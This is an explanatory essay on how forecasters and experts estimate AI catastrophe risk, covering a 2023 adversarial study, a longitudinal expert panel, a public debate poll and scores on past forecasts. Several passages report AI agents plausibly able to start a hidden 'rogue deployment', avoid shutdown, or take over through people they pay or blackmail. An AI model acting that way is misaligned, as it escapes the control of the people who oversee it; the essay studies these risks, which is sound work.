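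The organizers asked about one crux at a time, so several surprises before 2030 might together explain much more than 5 percent of the disagreement. But no single question is likely to settle a disagreement this large between two people, because they would probably have found it already.

The crux was also expected to reduce the disagreement mainly if the answer was no. If years of progress passed without these abilities appearing, Yael would worry less and Blake's view would hardly change. A yes would move their estimates further apart in percentage points.

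Participants disagreed about what a yes would mean. Five concerned participants would have raised their estimates by 5 to 20 points. Another, with the alias Ume, would have dropped from 60 percent to 3, reasoning that a dangerous system clever enough to have these abilities would hide them, so one that showed them to evaluators was probably on our side. Two skeptics would have gone up to 5 percent, one of them from 0.02 percent, because they thought such abilities would make AI very hard to control. A third, James, suspected that the answer might be "Yes, but only barely" and noted that the question didn't require the models to harm anyone.

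### Where the crux stands in late 2026

METR has since come close to answering yes. In an exercise described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge.

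This conclusion is weaker than the one the crux requires. Starting a small rogue deployment is easier than keeping it going while people try to shut it down, and METR assessed agents inside the companies, whereas the crux is about models at large. In 2023, two concerned participants had already named avoiding shutdown as the hardest requirement. One explained that copies running on cloud servers leave logs that people can trace.

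The crux is still open on this evidence, with four years to go. In 2023 the median skeptic put the chance of a yes at only 1 percent, which already looks too low, while the concerned group's 25 percent looks reasonable or perhaps low. Real incidents have also become a public issue. In September 2026, the president of METR discussed OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and wider patterns of risk from AI agents with a US Senate subcommittee (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

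Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI would need to speed up AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. If tests can't keep up with the models, evaluators may disagree about whether a model meets the requirements. In that case, the 2023 rules leave the decision to a panel of experts, who would have to work out what most of the relevant projects believe.

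If the answer turns out to be yes, the skeptics should, by their own account, become slightly more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues give the skeptics' median p(doom) after a yes as 1 percent in the main results and 0.25 percent in an appendix. Either would be a large relative increase from 0.1 percent but still far below the concerned group's median.

### The next thousand years

The study found more support for a third explanation, that the groups expected different things in the long run. Both groups thought powerful AI was likely to arrive. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent.

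The organizers asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said never.

Skeptics expected such a long delay because they thought some important tasks would be hard to automate and still need people, as had happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, perhaps because it cost too much or because governments decided against it. The concerned group put that chance at 4 percent. It expected human-level AI to speed up AI research and thought AI could act without robots, through computers and people it paid or blackmailed.

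The groups also disagreed about what goals AI would have. Skeptics thought only a small share of the goals an AI might have would require getting rid of humanity. Blake compared this to how people kill cockroaches in their kitchens without trying to exterminate them worldwide. Concerned participants answered, as the worried side had in the tournament, that AI could wipe us out without malice. One of them, Stella, argued that someone would eventually build a system with an unlimited goal, and that AI systems safe enough to respect strict limits might be unable to stop it.

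At a participant's suggestion, the organizers asked about a wider group of bad outcomes: AI causing extinction, the loss of half the population, or a world in which people in the median country rated their lives below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
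| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40 percent chance of a terrible outcome and the skeptics 30 percent. The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to nearly 40 percent, but medians of separate answers don't have to sum to the median for the whole. The concerned group thought the outcome would be mostly settled by 2100, while the skeptics spread the risk over centuries.

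80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) lists the skeptics' long-run worry among many thought-provoking conclusions from an interview with Karger. The finding corrects the idea that skeptics consider AI harmless. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." But the agreement between the two groups is less impressive than it looks, because the totals combine different fears. The skeptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group to people using AI to create a miserable dictatorship, and a far lower chance to AI deliberately killing everyone by 2100 (0.02 percent, against the concerned group's 12 percent). The forecasts also extend to the year 3023, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods.

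### Different starting points

The fourth explanation was that the two groups thought differently about the future in general. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out within decades. The concerned group found it more extraordinary to claim that humans would go on living safely alongside something much smarter, and pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

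Skeptics multiplied the probabilities of everything that must go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe, as Carlsmith had. Concerned participants started from what must go right to avoid one, as Soares had in his reply to Carlsmith. One participant, Teshi, called the first approach "default-success" and the second "default-failure".

We shouldn't expect eight weeks of discussion to bring together people who start this far apart. The participants mostly exchanged arguments, and nobody had much new information about what AI would do. Skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems. The concerned group thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something as unusual as AI.

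This may not be a general difference in outlook. A reader of the institute's announcement objected that the concerned participants might trust long theoretical arguments only about AI, and so might be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. Another suggested that the difference came from the positions themselves, because people who predict a break with history need a theory of why it will happen and can't point to the record as people who predict more of the same can. Telling these possibilities apart would require watching the same people argue about other subjects, which Rosenberg and colleagues suggest as future research.

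### Peers' opinions as a crux

For both groups, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like them would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk at 5 percent or more. The median skeptic's own estimate would move to 1 percent if that happened and 0.02 percent if it didn't. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimates had halved. The median concerned participant gave this a 20 percent chance and would lower their own estimate to 6 percent if it happened.

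Seven of the nine skeptics who responded to the same question about alignment researchers wouldn't have changed their estimates at all based on the answer. One of them, Gus, explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure why a change in their views should. The concerned group gave superforecasters' opinions some weight, but much less than alignment researchers' opinions.

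Rosenberg and colleagues think that people respond this way mostly because they take a peer's change of mind as a sign that important new evidence has turned up, not because they want to conform. That seems plausible. A question about peers' opinions in 2030 covers everything that might happen by then, including discoveries nobody has thought of yet, so it should score better than a question about any single event. It is less useful for learning what the evidence will be. And if both groups trust mainly their own peers, they can draw different conclusions from the same news.

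The question about alignment researchers was also expected to increase disagreement between the groups the most, by about 10 percent for the median pair. If the researchers don't become less worried, concerned participants will raise their estimates and skeptics won't change theirs. Paul Christiano, one of the five researchers, has become more worried since then.

### The narrow definition of catastrophe

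A commenter named Ryan argued under the institute's announcement that its definition would count only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from an AI takeover. In many of the others, AI systems take control of nearly everything and humanity permanently loses its future, but the population never falls below a million and the world economy grows enormously rather than shrinking.

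The organizers replied that they had wanted a broader definition but couldn't find a precise way to decide whether humanity had lost its potential. Their concerned advisers had thought extinction and permanent collapse would cover enough of the danger. The organizers had also checked the result with a question about AI killing more than 60 percent of people within five years. The table compares the answers with those for the wider group of bad outcomes.

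| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| More than 60 percent of people die | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the wider group of bad outcomes | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |

So the narrow definition exaggerated the disagreement as a ratio but understated it in percentage points. For a government deciding how much to spend on preventing AI disasters, the groups would be much closer on the broader questions, because 7.6 percent is already a large risk.

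Neither of the broader questions fully addresses Ryan's criticism, because a takeover in which most people survive and live fairly well wouldn't count in any row of the table. The closest question in the study was when AI would displace humans. It is a poor substitute, since it also covers futures in which people willingly hand decisions to AI that serves them well. But the groups gave median answers 405 years apart, which suggests they would still have disagreed strongly if asked about takeover.

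## The same people asked again: a panel and a public event, 2025–2026

The 2023 study followed 22 people for eight weeks, and each AI Impacts survey went to whoever had recently published. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying the same few hundred people about AI roughly once a month, to see how a larger group's opinions change over months of news. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that repeated surveys of one panel may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

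### Who is on the panel

The institute invited much-cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy organizations. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. Of these, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

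Each survey has five or six questions, and panelists explain their answers in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters earn $1,000. Panelists can also win prizes for good explanations and for accuracy on questions that can eventually be checked.

The panel's experts differ from those in the 2022 tournament, about 42 percent of whom had been to an effective altruism meetup. On the panel, 28 percent had ties to the movement, under a broad definition that counts anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. That is twice their share of the people invited, so they must have been more willing to join. Employees of the top AI companies were less willing, making up 18 percent of those invited but only 8 percent of those who answered. The institute weights the answers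 to correct for both imbalances, and Murphy and colleagues found that this hardly changed the results. Weighting can't correct the results, though, if the AI safety researchers who accepted are more worried than the ones who declined.

### AI's impact by 2040

The first question the institute repeated was how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Panelists answered it in the summer of 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. They used a scale from a book by Nate Silver, the statistician whose Trump forecast Yudkowsky criticized. It rates technologies roughly as the Richter scale rates earthquakes. In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, thezvi quotes Silver's explanation that the scale is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the impact. The scale has ten levels, and panelists divided 100 percent among the top six.

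| Level | Technology of the... | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | month | A leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | year | The videocassette recorder |
| 7 | decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | century | Electricity, cars |
| 9 | millennium | Agriculture, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | epoch | The rise of humans |

A panelist's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by the probabilities. Someone who gives 50 percent to level 7, 30 percent to level 8 and 20 percent to level 9 has an expected level of 7.7. Moving 10 percentage points from level 7 to level 9 would raise it by 0.2, which is as far as the average expert moved. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these averages for people who answered both times:

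| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

This comparison covers 264 experts and superforecasters, about two thirds of those who took part in the first three surveys. In 2025, the superforecasters most often picked "technology of the decade" as the most likely outcome. By 2026, they most often picked "technology of the century". The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38 to 53 percent.

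Of the participants, 74 percent ended within one point of their first answer, but some of them may still have changed their minds a great deal, because a point is a wide band. The names of levels 7 to 9 suggest that each step up is about ten times rarer than the last. A panelist could move 30 percentage points from "like social media" to "like the rise of humans" and change their answer by only 0.9 points.

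Estimates rose by more than a point for another 15 percent (about 40 people) and fell by more than a point for 11 percent (about 29). Either these people drew opposite conclusions from the same nine months of news, or their answers vary from day to day, as Christiano said his did. Two answers per person aren't enough to tell which. A third would help, because a real change of mind is more likely to last than a random jump.

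The average rise is probably real, however, because random ups and downs mostly cancel out across 264 people. Given how widely individual changes varied, chance would typically shift the average by only about 0.06 of a point.

These forecasts are not estimates of p(doom), because level 10 could include both an AI that cured every major disease and an AI that killed everyone. In the same survey, 70 percent of superforecasters and 58 percent of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, so the superforecasters, who raised their impact forecast the most, were also the more optimistic group. The answers do imply a rough ceiling of 11 percent on the experts' average probability of human extinction by 2040, since that is the average probability they gave level 10, and extinction would surely belong there.

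### Catastrophe if progress is slow or rapid

In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel directly about an AI catastrophe, using the 2022 tournament's threshold of more than a tenth of all living people dying within five years. Panelists gave estimates for two scenarios of what AI can do by the end of 2030.

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, but it rarely finds new solutions to hard problems. In the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans. It compresses years of research into weeks or months, writes prizewinning novels, and runs robots that can fix the plumbing in any home. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts:

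| Scenario for 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, since smaller disasters might lead to protective laws first. Carlsmith and Soares had argued about the same thing.

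The speed of progress therefore matters a good deal to the median expert. Suppose someone accepts the figures for 2100, considers the two scenarios equally likely and ignores anything in between. Learning which scenario came true would remove about 7 percent of their uncertainty about a catastrophe, by the entropy measure from the 2023 study. That is about as much as participants in that study expected from their best cruxes.

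Experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. In the rapid scenario, their median estimate for 2100 was 15 percent, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30 percent.

To combine the two scenario figures into one overall estimate, we would need to know how likely each scenario is. Suppose an expert gave 25 percent to slow progress, 25 percent to rapid progress and 50 percent to something in between. If they put the risk in the middle case at 5 percent, their overall estimate would be 5.5 percent. In 2025 the panel gave numbers that looked like the missing probabilities but turned out to mean something else.

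### A question about the other panelists

The institute asked panelists what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average answers were 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow progress, which Murphy and colleagues reported in November 2025 as the chances the average expert gave each scenario.

The difference looks pedantic, but it can change the answer a lot, as the pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed with an example. In a slightly simplified version, an expert believes there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 85 percent of the panel to recognize it. If it doesn't, she expects 20 percent to choose "rapid" anyway. The share she should expect is

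0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20 = 35 percent.

So she should answer 35 percent, although she thinks the chance of rapid progress is 23 percent. That answer is best because the institute penalizes the square of the error. If it penalized just the size of the error, she would do better to say 20 percent, the share she expects in the likelier case. Another expert might be certain that progress won't be rapid and still answer 23 percent, because she expects that share of her colleagues to wrongly judge that it was.

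Many panelists probably gave their own probability without noticing any of this. The scenario descriptions are long, and titotal points out that no reminder of the question follows them. One superforecaster admitted in an online comment that he had misread the question. The 23 percent therefore mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can now separate them.

The institute asked about the panel's vote because a vote can be counted, which lets it reward accuracy even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. Karger, who also works on the panel, argued that the question is useful even with a stubborn panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens, because he can still report honestly what he expects his colleagues to say. This is close to the idea behind reciprocal scoring, and it has the same weakness, which is that a single number can't separate what someone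 believes about AI from what he believes about the other panelists.

The institute corrected the wording in its paper, which now states that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger thought the problem did not greatly affect the paper's main findings, and titotal agreed that one flawed question out of 18 doesn't invalidate the rest. As a remedy, titotal proposes asking people for their own probabilities first and then adding a question about the panel that the institute can score.

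In spring 2026 the institute again asked about panelists' future opinions. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. A panelist could give a low probability either because they doubt the technology or because they doubt that the panel would ever agree on it. The question about AI's impact avoids this problem because panelists gave their own probabilities, but nobody will ever be able to score their answers.

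In a comment under titotal's post, Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also argues that even the slow scenario assumes far too much progress. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and there is no slower scenario to choose. This objection also affects the catastrophe figures. A year later, it looks stronger for robots than for mathematics, where AI has already made the kind of breakthroughs that the slow scenario leaves almost entirely to people. If progress in other areas is also faster than that scenario assumes, the experts' 2 percent will become a forecast about a world that no longer seems likely.

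### Superforecasters in 2022 and 2026

The superforecasters' medians from the 2026 survey, which Robins used in his worksheet, are not tied to a scenario, so readers can compare them with the medians from the 2022 tournament.

| Superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The odds for 2100 rose by about 13 percent, and those for 2050 by about 21 percent. These are small changes for a period that began before ChatGPT's release. The estimate for 2030 rose tenfold even though little more than half of the original time was left, but it only went from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

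The two surveys may not have reached the same superforecasters, and a change in who answers can shift the median by more than the difference we are trying to measure. In 2022, the superforecasters who answered the follow-up survey gave a median of 0.225 percent for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, while the median for all the superforecasters was 0.38 percent. The rise from 2.13 to 2.4 percent is proportionally much smaller than that gap.

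The conditions also differed. In 2022 participants gave their final answers after months of argument in teams, with prizes for persuading others and for predicting others' estimates. The 2026 panelists filled in one of a series of monthly questionnaires. That questionnaire also asked about slow and rapid progress, which may have made panelists think of dangers they would otherwise have overlooked. The figures don't rule out a moderate rise or fall among superforecasters, but they show no sign of a large one.

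Even if the superforecasters' opinion of the danger has changed little, they do expect AI to cause harm. They gave a 70 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts gave 62 percent. The superforecasters' median for a catastrophe by the same date is about 80 times lower than their median for this smaller disaster. When they answered Carlsmith's questions in 2023, they also expected trouble from AI but thought that people would contain it.

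Comparing the experts' forecasts with those from 2022 would be misleading, because the institute recruited different experts for the panel, including dozens of economists and a smaller share of people from effective altruism. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 12 percent for a catastrophe by 2100, with no assumption about progress. The panel's experts gave 10 percent even when they assumed rapid progress. The lower figure is more likely due to the change in experts than to a decline in worry during four years of fast progress.

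### Before and after an evening at Harvard

Panelists read the news between surveys, so nobody can tell which event or argument changed their estimates. In March 2026, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares tested the effect of a single evening of argument. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case he and Yudkowsky make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

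Attendees answered the same anonymous poll on their phones or computers before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the poll both times.

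*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range than before, six chose a lower one, and 54 chose the same one. The table divides the audience by how much they had already heard or read about the subject, and leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

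| Earlier familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The movement is smaller than it looks. A move from 50 to 62 percent multiplies the odds by 1.6, which is a smaller change than that of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, whose median fell from 6 to 3 percent, roughly halving the odds. But the wide ranges also hide some changes, because a person who went from 41 to 59 percent would count as not having moved. The fall among the self-described experts comes from only two people, so it could easily be chance.

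It makes sense that newcomers moved most, because someone who has known Soares's case for years has no reason to raise their estimate on hearing it again. Most participants in the 2023 study also knew the main arguments already, which helps explain why they hardly moved.

But the starting estimates are hard to reconcile with the idea that these arguments permanently raise people's p(doom). Before the event, people who knew a great deal about the subject gave about the same estimates as people who knew little. If learning the arguments had once added 12 points to the knowledgeable group's estimates, we might expect that group to have started higher. Perhaps the effect fades, or its members had since heard good counterarguments. Or perhaps newcomers who choose to attend such an event are already unusually worried.

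The audience was unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same words. People who have just heard a speaker argue that AI will kill everyone may also feel some pressure to give a higher number, though Kestin and Soares hoped that anonymity would reduce it. The 40 people who answered only the first poll may have been less impressed than those who stayed for the second. No comparison group heard a different talk, and Soares was one of the two people who analyzed the results. The second poll came at the end of the evening, so it can't show whether the newcomers still gave the higher numbers a month later.

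## How accurate the forecasters have been so far

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but the 2022 tournament also included questions about events only a few years away. By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

### AI improved faster than either group expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened. Three are language models' scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

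| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups expected slower progress, the superforecasters especially. The same general improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so someone who underestimated it once would do so every time. The fair ratio in the experts' favor is therefore probably much closer to 2.5 than to 65, which is how many times more probability the experts would have given the whole set if the results were independent and we could multiply their ratios.

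Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts may simply expect more from new technology in general, which would also explain why their AI forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters'.

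Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who would have placed at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Individual participants failed to beat two very simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula, but not enough to beat the trend formula.

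The formulas did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly, or about unlikely events that didn't happen. Their success should make us modest about anyone's ability to forecast things like the price of hydrogen. It is less relevant to p(doom), because a formula that assumes no change would be right about human extinction every year until it happened, however high the risk was.

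### Accuracy and worry were unrelated

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust. It compared participants' scores on the 38 questions with their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the others.

In the tournament, the people who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This would be a stronger argument for low estimates if people who are good at predicting events also gave lower ones, but they don't seem to.

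The finding doesn't prove that short-run skill is irrelevant, though. Participants answered different sets of questions, so luck must have played a large part in their scores. If luck accounted for half the variation, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as 0.14, and chance alone can easily produce a correlation that size among 169 people. The scores also combine different subjects, so someone who foresaw the Olympiad result could have lost that advantage by being too optimistic about carbon capture.

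More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. The institute can then check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about extinction from those who forecast less well.

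The same problem now affects AI forecasters. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that researchers now need to learn how the AIs' accuracy declines on other kinds. This should be easier to measure than it was with 169 people, because an AI system can answer thousands of questions.

### The Millennium Prize problems

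Forecasters' biggest surprise since the tournament has been in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. By the summer of 2025 mathematicians had solved one. That summer the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve it. Murphy and colleagues report a median of 20 percent by the end of 2030 and 60 percent by the end of 2040. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 10 to 50 percent for 2030 and from 30 to 81 percent for 2040.

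About sixteen months later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), AI also seems to have solved another in September, on the equations of fluid flow.

Other forecasters had been further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people gave a median date of December 2035 for *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). Its conditions are stricter, because the AI has to work alone and a journal has to publish the proof.

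The panel's 20 percent was a better forecast than it looks, because the rules for a yes are strict. The answer counts as yes only if the Clay Institute reports a solution, and a group of five mathematicians may then have to judge how much the AI contributed. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance by mathematicians. The wait was seven years for the one problem solved earlier.

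A proof from late 2026 therefore can't count by the end of 2027, and one published after 2028 can't count by the end of 2030. Mayland noticed this and gave only a 2 percent chance for 2027, but 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. Todd describes his forecast of 7 percent for December 2027 as "woefully off". If he was answering the panel's question, the official answer will be no and his forecast will score well, even though he was wrong about AI.

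The delay matters much less for the 2040 forecast. The median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of doing it by then, and AI did it within a year and a half. The experts clearly expected a longer wait, although 60 percent isn't a bad forecast for something that happened.

Mayland's forecast was higher than the panel's mainly because he took Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, seriously. Hassabis had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, but another company solved one first.

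### Who came closest on AI progress

Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He had taken part in the expert panel, and his answers were more bullish than most.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
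| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. When a leader promised something in six months, six to eighteen months would have been a good forecast.

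Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend lasted. He also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test can be as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. He says he corrected both mistakes and made better forecasts from the end of 2025.

Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, so these results support his own view. All his measures also cover the same 18 months of rapid progress, and slower progress would have made other forecasters look more accurate. Forecasters weren't too cautious about everything. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

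Another group predicted AI test scores more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most were fairly new to AI work, and three quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that machines able to outdo human workers at every task would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. They guessed too high on a software test (88 percent against an actual 80.9) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62 against 82).

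The forecasters did worse on events outside the tests. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", and it did. A group with high p(doom)s could therefore forecast test results well, and most of its biggest errors were underestimates of AI. Those who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 were about as accurate on the tests as those who expected it later, so we can't use this comparison to decide which of them to believe about the longer run.

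Some worried forecasters expected too much. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, whose answers to Carlsmith's questions gave estimates of 65 and 30 percent, helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that their measurable predictions had come true at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario. By July 2026, with more data, they put the figure at about 75 percent. If underestimating AI counts against people with low p(doom)s, overestimating it should count a little against people with high ones. But Kokotajlo and Lifland were closer than almost anyone who expected little to happen, and their scenario showed the course of events they thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast.

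### From faster progress to greater danger

It is tempting to conclude that people who underestimated AI's abilities must have underestimated its danger too. That conclusion needs four further premises, and they aren't equally good:

1. The tests measure abilities that could make AI dangerous.
2. People who expected too little progress over a few years also expect too little over the rest of the century.
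3. A catastrophe is more likely if AI becomes more capable, or does so sooner.
4. Forecasters made no other mistakes that cancel this one out.

An AI that can solve Olympiad problems can't necessarily take over a power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that exam scores don't even let us predict whether AI will replace workers. But OpenAI's rating for weapons is much closer to the danger people fear, and the Epoch AI group underestimated that rating too. A link between test scores and danger is therefore plausible, but the tournament's four AI results don't establish it.

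A forecaster can be wrong about when advanced AI will arrive and still be right about the outcome. In 2022 the median superforecaster expected very advanced AI by 2060. If it arrives in 2030 instead, there will be more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong, and fewer in which to prepare. But the superforecasters' low estimates didn't assume that AI would stay weak all century, so their mistake about the pace removes only part of the case for a low estimate.

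Forecasters mostly accept that faster progress is more dangerous, and the panel's experts put the risk five times as high for rapid progress as for slow. But in the survey after the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1 percent even assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. So a superforecaster who now admits to having been completely wrong about the pace of progress has reason to move to about 1 percent. Moving to 10 percent would require them to change their mind about what such AI would do and whether people could stop it, and a mathematics score provides very little evidence about either.

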